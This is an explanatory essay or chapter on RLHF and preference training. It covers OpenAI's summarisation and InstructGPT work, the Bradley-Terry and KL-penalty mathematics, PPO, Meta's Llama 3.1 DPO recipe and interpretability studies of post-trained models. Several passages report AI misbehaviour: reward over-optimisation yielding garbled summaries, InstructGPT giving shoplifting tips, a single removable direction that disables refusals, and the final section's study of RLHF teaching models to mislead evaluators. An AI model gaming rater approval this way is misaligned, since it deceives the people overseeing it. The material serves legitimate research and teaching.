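Like Scale's raters, the contractors tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write up to the maximum length allowed. Adjusting for length reduced the 70% preference to 65%. Scale's raters had picked the longest option to save time, but the contractors were paid by the hour and had no such reason. They may have genuinely preferred longer summaries, which can cover more of a post.

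Over-optimisation was still a risk with better raters. OpenAI trained models with progressively weaker KL penalties and asked the contractors to judge their summaries. Past a certain point, models that scored higher with the reward model wrote worse summaries. For example, one post came from a 28-year-old who wondered whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. A heavily optimised model's summary of it began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended in swearing.

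Even the good models made factual mistakes, and their Reddit summaries got a perfect overall score from the contractors only 45% of the time. To save money, OpenAI did not test whether spending the same budget on high-quality written summaries would have worked as well. The study therefore can't settle the later argument over whether imitation could have done nearly as much as RLHF.

OpenAI had also made its own researchers' judgement the standard for the contractors. It thought this reasonable for summaries, where people broadly agree on what is good. For tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave, it said developers should have members of the groups the technology affects help define good behaviour and serve as raters.

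## InstructGPT, 2022: the method in full and what it changed

OpenAI could tell its contractors fairly exactly what made a good summary. But InstructGPT had to handle whatever the company's customers typed, including requests for stories, adverts, advice and explanations of code. Ouyang and colleagues kept the method OpenAI had used on summaries, and published its formulas and settings.

### What people supplied

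OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs and wrote answers to delicate prompts. The researchers did the flagging and ranking too, and looked for candidates who agreed with them roughly 75% of the time or more, so OpenAI chose the contractors partly for sharing the researchers' preferences.

Many of the prompts came from customers who had tried an earlier InstructGPT on OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting with models, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed. Contractors wrote the rest. They had to write the first ones because customers rarely gave GPT-3 direct instructions. In the data for the reward model, about 46% of the customers' prompts asked for a new piece of text, 12% asked an open question and 11% asked for ideas. At least 96% of the data was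 in English.

| Stage | Training prompts | Written by contractors | From customers | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | Wrote an answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | Ranked four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because ranking four answers gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36. But many of those pairs share an answer, so when OpenAI shuffled them all together, the reward model was trained on the same answer many times and began to memorise the data. OpenAI solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt in a single step.

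The contractors also had to decide what to do when a helpful answer was untrue or harmful. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests, because that was what it "really" cared about. It postponed training a model to refuse requests.

### From rankings to scores

A reward model has to produce a number, but a ranking contains only an order. OpenAI connected the two with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give in its usual form. If answer A has the score s(A) and answer B has the score s(B), then

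P(a rater prefers A to B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)))

where exp(s) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power s. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(s(A)) shows that only the gap between the scores matters:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), where gap = s(A) − s(B)

If two answers have the same score, the rater is equally likely to choose either. A 1-point gap gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being chosen, a 2-point gap 88%, and a 3-point gap 95%. Each further point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, as in OpenAI's work on GPT-2. Adding 100 points to every score wouldn't change these probabilities, so OpenAI had to choose a zero point, and it shifted the scores until the contractors' own written answers averaged 0.

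The reward model started as a language model. OpenAI removed the final layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, and put in one that produces a single number. For each pair, the Bradley-Terry formula then gives a probability to the choice that the contractor actually made, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log P(the rater prefers the answer they chose)

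If the reward model scores the contractor's choice 2 points above the other answer, the loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the contractor's choice is 2 points behind. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. The higher the probability the formula gave to the opposite choice, the more strongly a pair pushes the two scores apart. That probability is 12% when the contractor's choice is 2 points ahead and 88% when it is 2 points behind, so the reward model learns most from choices it failed to predict.

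OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size. It found that training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable.

Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, point out that the Bradley-Terry formula was a choice, and that the method assumes a single score can express people's aims and a neural network can approximate that score. This is a strong assumption, because a single score can't represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also can't distinguish two answers that everyone finds about equally good from two that split raters about evenly, since the scores in both pairs are nearly equal.

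### Reward minus a charge for drifting

In the reinforcement learning stage, OpenAI trained the policy to make the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over the prompts and the policy's own answers:

score from the reward model − β × log(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

The old probability is the one that the supervised model gave. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives the KL penalty its name. β controls how heavily the policy is penalized for moving away from the supervised model, and OpenAI set it to 0.02. When it tried other values, contractors gave poor ratings to models trained with β at 0 or 2, and the best results came from values around 0.01 to 0.02.

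The penalty protects against a faulty reward model, but *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that training on the reward alone would be a mistake even if the reward were perfect. The best policy would give all its probability to the highest-scoring answer, so it would write the same story every time it was asked for one about a frog.

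With the penalty, there is an exact formula for the best possible policy. Let p(y) be the old probability of answer y, r(y) its score, and q(y) its ideal new probability. Then

q(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β).

To prove this, we take logarithms of the formula for q and rearrange, which gives r(y) = β log(q(y)/p(y)) + β log Z. If a policy gives answer y with probability π(y), the answer's score minus its penalty is r(y) − β log(π(y)/p(y)). Substituting for r(y) cancels p(y) and leaves β log Z − β log(π(y)/q(y)). Averaged over the policy's answers, log(π(y)/q(y)) is the KL divergence between the policy and q, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. Since Z doesn't depend on the policy, the average score minus penalty is highest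 when the policy matches q.

Suppose a model can give only two answers to a prompt. It gives the bad one, which scores 0, with probability 90% and the good one, which scores 2, with probability 10%. With β = 1, the bad answer's weight is 0.9 × exp(0) = 0.9, and the good answer's weight is 0.1 × exp(2), or about 0.74. The good answer's share of the total is 0.74/1.64, or about 45%. With β = 0.5, the good answer's weight rises to 0.1 × exp(4), or about 5.46, and its share rises to about 86%.

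The table gives the average reward, the KL divergence and the result of subtracting the charge for several policies, including those two:

| Probability of the good answer | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward minus charge, β = 1 | Reward minus charge, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 45% | 0.90 | 0.41 | **0.49** | 0.70 |
| 86% | 1.72 | 1.59 | 0.13 | **0.92** |
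| 100% | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 | 0.85 |

With β = 1, always giving the good answer is worse than not training at all.

OpenAI's β of 0.02 would multiply the good answer's weight in this example by exp(100). This is less extreme than it looks because real answers are long, so any exact wording has a tiny probability. If each token in a 100-token answer has a probability of about 37%, the whole answer has a probability of about exp(−100). A lead of 2 points could therefore take one particular wording from almost never appearing to appearing fairly often.

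Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule for updating a belief, with the old probability as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. This fits the weak reading of the claim about human feedback well, because the feedback only reweights answers the model could already give. An answer with an old probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward, because the formula only multiplies the old probability.

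A language model gives every possible answer a probability above zero. But if an answer is so unlikely that the policy never generates it during training, the reward model never scores it, which has much the same effect as a probability of zero. This is one reason to begin with supervised fine-tuning on written examples. If fine-tuning first raised the good answer from 10% to 50%, the same 2-point lead with β = 1 would take it to 88% instead of 45%.

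The formula describes only the ideal result for a fixed starting model and a fixed list of answers, so it doesn't prove that RLHF can never teach a model anything. In a real network, the same weights affect every answer, so rewarding one kind of answer can make related ones more likely, and a long series of small changes can enable the policy to write something it would never have written at the start.

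### How the training gets there

Nobody can simply calculate the ideal policy, because finding Z would mean scoring every possible answer to every prompt. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula so that developers can train on preferences without a separate reward model, but OpenAI in 2022 had to approach the ideal by trial and error. It used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had developed for simulated robots and video games. For InstructGPT, it worked as follows:

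1. The policy writes answers to a batch of 512 prompts.
2. The reward model scores each answer, and the program subtracts the KL charge token by token.
3. Another network, the value model, estimates at each point in an answer how much reward the policy can expect from there. The difference between the reward that actually follows and this estimate is called the advantage.
4. The program makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable, by a limited amount.
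5. The updated policy writes the next batch.

The advantage matters because some prompts are harder than others. A score of 1 is low for a prompt where the policy usually gets 3, but high for one where it usually gets −2. Without the value model, training would reinforce mediocre answers to easy prompts.

The limit in the fourth step makes the algorithm "proximal". OpenAI split each batch into eight parts and updated the policy after each one. By the last part, the policy differed slightly from the one that had generated the answers, so their advantages were slightly out of date. PPO therefore uses the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the policy generated it. With OpenAI's setting, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage by more than 20% brings no further benefit in that round. For a token that started at 30%, the benefit stops at 36%.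 Similarly, lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage by more than 20% brings no further benefit. The limit doesn't apply to changes in the wrong direction, which still count in full.

Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. With the 20% limit, the average score was 0.82. Without any limit or penalty, it was −0.39, because on one task the training made the robot perform much worse than the random policy.

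This limit is separate from the KL penalty. It restricts only how far the policy moves in one round, so the policy could still end up anywhere after enough rounds. The KL penalty lowers the reward based on the policy's total distance from the supervised model, however slowly it got there.

The model generated 256,000 answers over the whole run, or about eight for each prompt. For the largest model, the run used about 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second. Supervised fine-tuning used 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and pretraining GPT-3 had used 3,640.

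### Losses on standard tests

Training GPT-3 on contractors' preferences made it worse at several things it already did well. OpenAI called this an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would avoid a method that made their models safer but less capable.

To reduce the loss, Ouyang and colleagues also trained the policy with each PPO update to predict text from GPT-3's original training data, using eight pretraining examples for every answer. This adds a third term to the objective, γ × the average log probability of the pretraining text, with γ set to 27.8. Unless they specify otherwise, they use the name InstructGPT for models trained this way.

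The following scores are for the 175-billion-parameter models without worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | PPO without pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, questions about a paragraph | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, questions that need counting or arithmetic | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
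| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Reinforcement learning caused most of the loss on SQuAD and translation, and the mixture recovered much of it. On DROP, nearly all of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning. Some of that loss may reflect the form of the answers more than weaker arithmetic, because the supervised model scored slightly higher than GPT-3 on DROP when the prompt included worked examples.

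OpenAI also tried raising β to limit the model's drift. Even at 100 times the usual value, this didn't restore the test scores of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the KL penalty measures drift only on answers to customers' prompts, few of which resemble the exercises in the tests.

### What the contractors preferred

For the main test, OpenAI used prompts from customers whose data it had kept out of training, and had contractors compare and rate the models' answers. The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which was the result that had impressed Kim at Scale AI.

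Since GPT-3 hadn't been trained to follow instructions, OpenAI also tested it with a prefix of examples that prompted it to do so. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for the best prefix, and OpenAI used the better one. Contractors still preferred InstructGPT's outputs 71% of the time. So a good prompt gave GPT-3 some of InstructGPT's advantage, but not most of it.

The most direct evidence on steering comes from comparing InstructGPT with the supervised model, which had learned only from written answers. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for a large part of the improvement, since the supervised model beat even GPT-3 with the prefix. InstructGPT beat the supervised model of the same size about 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1 point in the Bradley-Terry model.

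This is good evidence that training on rankings added something to training on examples. As in the summarisation study, though, OpenAI didn't test whether the same effort spent on more written answers would have worked as well. Christiano's view that imitation works nearly as well could still be right, but a 73% preference is a larger gap than "nearly" suggests.

The source of the data seems to have mattered a lot. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of academic language tasks, FLAN and T0. Contractors preferred the supervised model, trained on about 13,000 written answers, to either of these models more than 70% of the time. The academic collections consist largely of tasks that a program can grade, such as classification, while most customers wanted the model to write something.

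These numbers were not measured on the exact models that customers used. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI said it had trained those models on the same human feedback using a "similar but slightly different training method".

### Facts, insults and hedging

Some customer tasks, such as summarising a document, require an answer based only on the text in the prompt. On these tasks, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, and GPT-3 did so 41% of the time. This comparison doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from the rankings.

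The evidence on general truthfulness is less clear. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that can lead a model to repeat common misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues say in their introduction that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results section they call the improvements found by human judges "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. Under automatic scoring, the largest model rose from 25% to 69%, but Ouyang and colleagues thank two of the test's creators in their acknowledgements for pointing out that such scoring exaggerated the gains. The smaller improvements found by human judges are therefore probably more accurate.

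InstructGPT followed instructions about tone more closely than GPT-3 did, but it was not less toxic in general. When OpenAI asked for polite and respectful continuations, InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic ones than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when OpenAI asked for biased and offensive language, InstructGPT was considerably more toxic than GPT-3. It did no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias.

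Because the contractors had put helpfulness first, we would expect InstructGPT to answer harmful questions. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced a list of similar questions, including how to get away with murder. InstructGPT, which had learned to answer the question, suggested wrapping food in foil, switching bar codes and befriending an employee.

InstructGPT also hedged. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict this, and listed the cannonball's size, weight and density among the unknowns. GPT-3 had answered that the pumpkin was a strong magnet. OpenAI had told its contractors to reward humility about what one knows, and the researchers suspected that this had taught the reward model to favour hedging. They didn't test this, but if they were right, one instruction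 to the contractors had made the finished model hedge more.

### What 73% agreement means

Two contractors who ranked the same pair of answers agreed 72.6% of the time. Tossing coins would have given 50%.

Suppose every pair had the same gap in quality, and each rater independently picked the favoured answer with probability p. Two raters agree if both pick it or both reject it, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². For this to equal about 73%, p must be about 84%, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. Each rater would then pick the less favoured answer about one time in six.

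Real pairs vary, and raters would also agree about 73% of the time if they were unanimous on 45% of pairs and tossed a coin on the other 55%.

The reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices of the contractors it had learned from. How good that is depends on how their disagreements were spread across the pairs. If raters were equally likely to disagree on every pair, a perfect reward model could have predicted 84%, well above OpenAI's result. If they all agreed on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, no reward model could have beaten 73%, and OpenAI's was almost perfect. OpenAI would have needed many raters for each pair to find out which case was closer to the truth. It usually had one, to save money, so it also couldn't see which prompts divided people, as some do even when the judges are well qualified.

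A model could also have learned the habits of these particular contractors. To check this, OpenAI recruited a separate group who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors. OpenAI also divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested how well they predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, only slightly lower than for the contractors whose choices were used in training.

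So InstructGPT had learned more than the quirks of 40 individuals. But the new group came from the same two suppliers, and the five groups had all passed the same screening test, so neither check could detect a preference that people recruited this way generally share.

### Whose preferences these were

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their own preferences also shaped the data, since they wrote the contractors' instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Customers also influenced the data by supplying the prompts. Most of these customers came off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which tilted the group towards the company's networks.

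The contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the nineteen who answered a voluntary survey, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and roughly three-quarters were under 35. Most said they enjoyed the work and OpenAI paid them fairly.

These groups could want different things. Contractors judged prompts without knowing who had sent them or why. A customer building a product might want a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which its users may not want. The researchers wrote that they did not claim that they, the contractors or the customers were the right source of preferences, and that no one could train a system to suit everybody at once. They also doubted that the average preference was always the right target. For text that particularly affects a minority group, they suggested giving more weight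 to raters from that group, or training models that can adapt to the values of different groups.

### What later recipes kept

Developers have long since replaced the models in these tests, and an assistant that explained how to shoplift would now count as a failure. The mathematics has changed much less. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) still introduces preference training with the Bradley-Terry loss and a reward limited by a KL penalty.

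PPO now has more alternatives. In its full form it needs four models: the policy, the reward model, the value model and a frozen copy of the starting model for calculating the KL penalty. According to Lambert's textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, several later algorithms save memory by dropping the value model. One of them, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is particularly popular for training models to reason. The algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how they limit each update. Lambert thinks the data affects the result more than the choice of algorithm does.

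The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions work that replaces the KL penalty with a different measure of distance, which provably protects against over-optimisation in a method that trains directly on preferences. The survey also notes that PPO and similar algorithms work with any reward, including an automatic check, so developers could keep InstructGPT's training loop without the contractors' rankings.

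## Llama 3.1: preference training without the reinforcement learning loop

With Llama 3.1, which it released in July 2024, Meta kept the human comparisons and dropped the reinforcement learning.

Meta published the base models as well as the assistants, in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Outsiders can therefore compare a model's outputs and internal workings before and after post-training, which they can't do with ChatGPT.

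*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports that Meta's largest assistant performed about as well as GPT-4 on a wide range of tests. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, it scored 88.6, compared with 85.6 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. So in 2024 a developer could build a leading assistant without reinforcement learning. The team had avoided reinforcement learning because they considered its algorithms less stable and harder to use on very large models.

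### Six rounds of comparing and selecting

Meta went through the following steps six times:

1. Raters talked to the current models and compared two answers at each turn, usually choosing between the work of two different models. They marked how much better the preferred answer was, and could then edit it to improve it further.
2. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.
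3. For each prompt, the latest assistant wrote between 10 and 30 answers, and the reward model picked the best. Researchers call this rejection sampling, or best-of-n.
4. Meta fine-tuned the model on the winning answers, together with a large amount of other model-written data and a little written by people.
5. It trained the result on the newest comparisons with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model.

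Selecting the best of several samples is a simple way to steer a model. Suppose an assistant gives an excellent answer 3% of the time. Thirty samples will include at least one such answer about 60% of the time, and if the reward model scores it highest, it becomes a training example for the assistant to imitate. Like PPO, the method can't reinforce an answer that the model never produces.

The RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* notes that the reward model in this recipe "only filters". A year earlier, for Llama 2, Meta had followed the selection step with PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Meta tried PPO again for Llama 3 and found that DPO needed less computing power and gave better results, especially on IFEval.

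Meta trained only on pairs where the rater had called one answer "better" or "significantly better", and discarded the closer calls. This gives a cleaner signal, but it also removes many of the cases where people would disagree. Meta's staff also applied their own taste when they wrote rules to remove or rebalance the excessive emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in the early data.

### How the reward model cancels out

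DPO begins with the formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty, rearranged to give the reward. With p(y) and q(y) again standing for an answer's old and ideal new probabilities, it is

r(y) = β log(q(y)/p(y)) + β log Z

This would be useless for training on its own, because nobody can calculate Z. But the Bradley-Terry formula for a rater's choice uses only the gap between two rewards. Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so when we subtract the reward of answer B from the reward of answer A, it disappears:

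gap = β log(q(A)/p(A)) − β log(q(B)/p(B))

Rafailov and colleagues then put the policy they were training, π, in place of the unknown q. The policy should make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which gives the loss

loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−gap))), where gap = β log(π(chosen)/p(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/p(rejected))

This is the loss OpenAI used to train InstructGPT's reward model, except that an answer's score is now β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. Calculating the loss only requires running the two answers through the policy and a frozen copy of the starting model, so the policy doesn't have to generate any text during training.

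At the start, the policy and the frozen copy are identical, so the gap is 0. Meta set β to 0.1. To reach a gap of 2, where the formula gives the rater's choice a probability of 88%, the policy has to shift the odds between the two answers by a factor of exp(20), or about 485 million. The answers in Meta's comparisons averaged 284 tokens, so the policy could do this by making each token of the chosen answer about 3.5% more probable and each token of the rejected one about 3.5% less probable.

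The DPO loss depends only on how probable the chosen answer is relative to the rejected one, so it can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less probable, if the rejected answer's probability falls faster. Meta therefore added a smaller term that rewards the model for giving the chosen answer a high probability. It also left the special tokens that mark the end of a message out of the loss. These tokens appear in both answers, so training pushed their probability up and down at once, and the Llama Team suspected that this had caused models to repeat themselves or stop abruptly.

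DPO depends on raters as much as PPO does. Both use the same comparisons, assume that a single score can explain them, and in theory lead to the same ideal policy. If raters prefer a confident false answer to a cautious true one, DPO makes the false answer more probable, with no reward model in between.

### What fresh samples add

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that under idealised conditions it makes no difference whether a developer trains a model directly on a fixed set of comparisons or first trains a reward model on them and then optimises against it. The reward model can't add any information about what people want, because it is trained only on those same comparisons.

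In practice, using a separate reward model helps. Swamy and colleagues trained small open models to summarise Reddit posts, using the human comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 study. They trained some with DPO on the comparisons alone. For others, they sampled 25 new summaries of each post from the current model, ranked them with a reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the fresh samples raised the win rate by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed about the same when they used only a fraction of the data.

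Their explanation is that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn the simpler task from limited data, and optimising against it then narrows the search to policies that do well by a simple standard. If so, the advantage of fresh samples should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. They tested this with two-word summaries, where fresh samples gained about 1 point at most. They also scored summaries by the words each shared, in order, with a human reference. A judge would then need to know the reference, and anyone who knew it could write it out. Fresh samples gained nothing in this test. These are good tests, although GPT-4o both supplied the preferences for the two-word summaries and judged the results.

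Neither approach used PPO, so this comparison is not evidence for a particular reinforcement learning algorithm. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared DPO with GRPO, the PPO relative that does without a value model. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant and trained it further on prompts from ChatGPT users, with an existing reward model scoring the answers. They also varied how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote those answers. GPT-4 judged the results:

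| Further training | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| DPO, all answers from the starting model | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, writer updated every 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| DPO, writer updated every step | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO, writer updated every step | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Fresh answers made a large difference, but updating the model that wrote them at every step was hardly better than updating it every ten steps. GRPO did no better than DPO with fresh answers. The effect was similar but smaller on maths problems whose answers could be checked automatically. On one standard maths test, DPO on the starting model's answers reached 54%, while all the methods with fresher answers reached 57% to 59%.

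A more recent experiment suggests that even the fresh answers matter less than they seem to. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) attribute much of the advantage of repeated rounds of DPO to the separate preference model. They trained one on the original comparisons and used it to replace each all-or-nothing choice with a probability, such as a 70% chance that answer A is preferred. Training on these probabilities, without any new answers, worked about as well as the repeated rounds and took about 42% less time.

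The case for fresh samples is stronger when people also judge them afresh. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse a simplified model in which every new batch of answers gets labels that reflect people's true preferences. Each update brings the policy closer to the target, so the next batch contains more of the answers worth comparing. Cutting the error to a tenth can take a hundred times as many comparisons when all the answers come from the starting model, whereas with new batches the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy. Meta's six rounds have some of this advantage, since its raters judged answers from new models each time.

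Fresh samples can also make training less effective if the judge isn't good enough. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a weak model supplied the preferences for training a stronger one, and training on a fixed dataset consistently worked better than training on fresh samples. Unlike the stronger model's new answers, the fixed data resembled what the weak model had learned from.

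Meta returned to online reinforcement learning with Llama 4. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a compilation of public information about the models, describes light supervised fine-tuning, followed by online reinforcement learning and then light DPO. Meta, as quoted in *Bluesky Thread* (2025), explained that fine-tuning and DPO "can over-constrain the model", limiting exploration during reinforcement learning and reducing accuracy, particularly in reasoning, coding and maths. Programs can often check answers in those subjects, so the change is only weak evidence about what training on human preferences needs.

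### Partisan structure under a neutral manner

In *The Neutral Mask* (June 2026), the political scientist Wendy Tam studied how deeply post-training changes a model by comparing the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model with the assistant made from it. Tam concluded that post-training had taught the model not to express partisan views but had left the structure underlying those views in place.

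Each layer of a language model turns every token of a text into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Tam had earlier run 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the assistant and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the hidden states which party a tweet came from. The probe worked best at layer 18 of 32, where it would score a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one about 93.5% of the time. Its weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, so any text can be given a partisan score based on how far it lies along that direction.

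For the new study, Tam gave both models the openings of 84 sentences on political, historical, scientific and everyday subjects. The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, and the assistant's from −0.01 to 0.39. The base model's texts also varied more. Given "The Heritage Foundation promotes", the base model produced text in the foundation's voice that praised free enterprise and limited government. The assistant's text described Heritage as a conservative think tank and listed its positions. The two models' texts on how to cook a steak contained similar advice.

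Tam then looked for more specific features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Hers had 32,768 entries, of which 64 could be active at once. To work out what an entry represented, she read the 30 tweets that activated it most strongly. She found five entries with recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy. These were occasionally active in the base model, but all five were at zero in the assistant for all 84 prompts.

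On 83 of the 84 prompts, the entry that contributed most to the assistant's partisan score represented formal text with numbered points and cited sources. Republicans used this format more in the tweets, which helps explain why the assistant scored as slightly Republican while writing balanced text. John Schulman had traced ChatGPT's bullet points to raters' tastes, and a similar tendency appears here inside another company's model.

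To test whether individual features affected what the models wrote, Tam added them to the hidden states during generation. She generated 360 texts from each model, using 12 prompts. When she turned up the anti-Biden feature, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the assistant still described what the programmes were designed to do. Tam concludes that post-training cut the connection between the partisan features and the text.

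That conclusion goes a little too far. In her earlier work, pushing the assistant along the whole partisan direction made it reverse its stance on political questions, so some connection must remain. This is also the best evidence that partisan structure survives in the assistant. Tam also notes that steering shifted both models' partisan scores by identical amounts, but steering adds the same numbers to both, so this would have happened whatever the models had learned.

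It is also harder to show that the structure came unchanged from the base model. Tam trained the probe only on the assistant, and she warns that the base model's scores may not measure partisanship the same way. A probe trained separately on the base model would help settle this.

Tam uses "RLHF" to mean Meta's entire post-training recipe, including fine-tuning on model-written answers, so her comparison can't show that raters' preferences produced the neutral manner. It also covers only one small model and one country's party politics. Tam acknowledges that other developers' models may work differently.

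### What post-training builds

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, examined the same pair of models and found that post-training had barely changed where they store factual knowledge or how they represent truth. They fed a model a false statement, such as one placing Seattle in France, and replaced one hidden state at a time with the corresponding one from a true statement. If this moved the model's output from "false" towards "true", that position held relevant knowledge. The positions were almost the same in the base model and the assistant, with correlations of at least 0.98 on every dataset. A probe for truth trained on the base model also worked about as well on the assistant as one trained on the assistant itself.

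But the assistant had also developed something new. Hidden states copied from the base model into the assistant nearly always worked, while those copied the other way often failed.

The change was clearest for refusals. Du and colleagues found a direction in the assistant's hidden states that controlled whether it refused a request. Removing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the equivalent direction found in the base model left them at 95%. So post-training had built much of the assistant's mechanism for refusing, rather than only activating one the base model already had. But newly built behaviour can be fragile, since removing a single direction disabled it.

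Steering seems shallow in the sense that post-training leaves much of the base model's knowledge and opinions in place, even when the assistant no longer expresses them. But post-training can also add new internal structure.

Meta's test scores for the 8-billion-parameter model show a similar split:

| Test | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 66.7 | 69.4 |
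| GSM8K, school maths problems | 57.2 | 84.5 |
| MATH, competition maths | 20.3 | 51.9 |
| HumanEval, short programs | 37.2 | 72.6 |

Meta did not always prompt the two models in the same way, so some of these gains may come from the prompts. Still, scores in maths and programming rose far more than those for broad knowledge, which hardly improved.

Meta avoided teaching the model new facts at this stage. It wanted the model to "know what it knows", so it had Llama write questions about passages from the pretraining data and answer each one several times. If the answers to a question were consistently informative but wrong, Meta trained the model to decline to answer it.

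Meta did try to teach the model more about programming. Only about 7% of the human comparisons concerned code, but Meta used models to generate more than 2.7 million coding examples. Training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own unchecked output did not improve it and sometimes made it worse. Meta then ran about a million of the generated solutions through automatic checks and tests, had the model correct those that failed, and kept only the dialogues that passed. That part of the improvement can't be attributed to raters' preferences.

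## An experiment in which training made wrong answers more convincing

Meta could run Llama's programs and discard the ones that failed. Many chatbot answers can't be tested this way, so a rater has to judge from the answer itself whether it is right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what happens when training rewards a model for passing that kind of inspection. After training, their models were right about as often as before, but people accepted many more of their wrong answers.

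### Approval without accuracy

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks for which they knew the correct answers. One used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. The model had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. Several people with no time limit had determined the correct answers. The other used APPS, a set of hard programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

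The researchers fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on example answers, then trained them with PPO. They tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind, and the other on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers.

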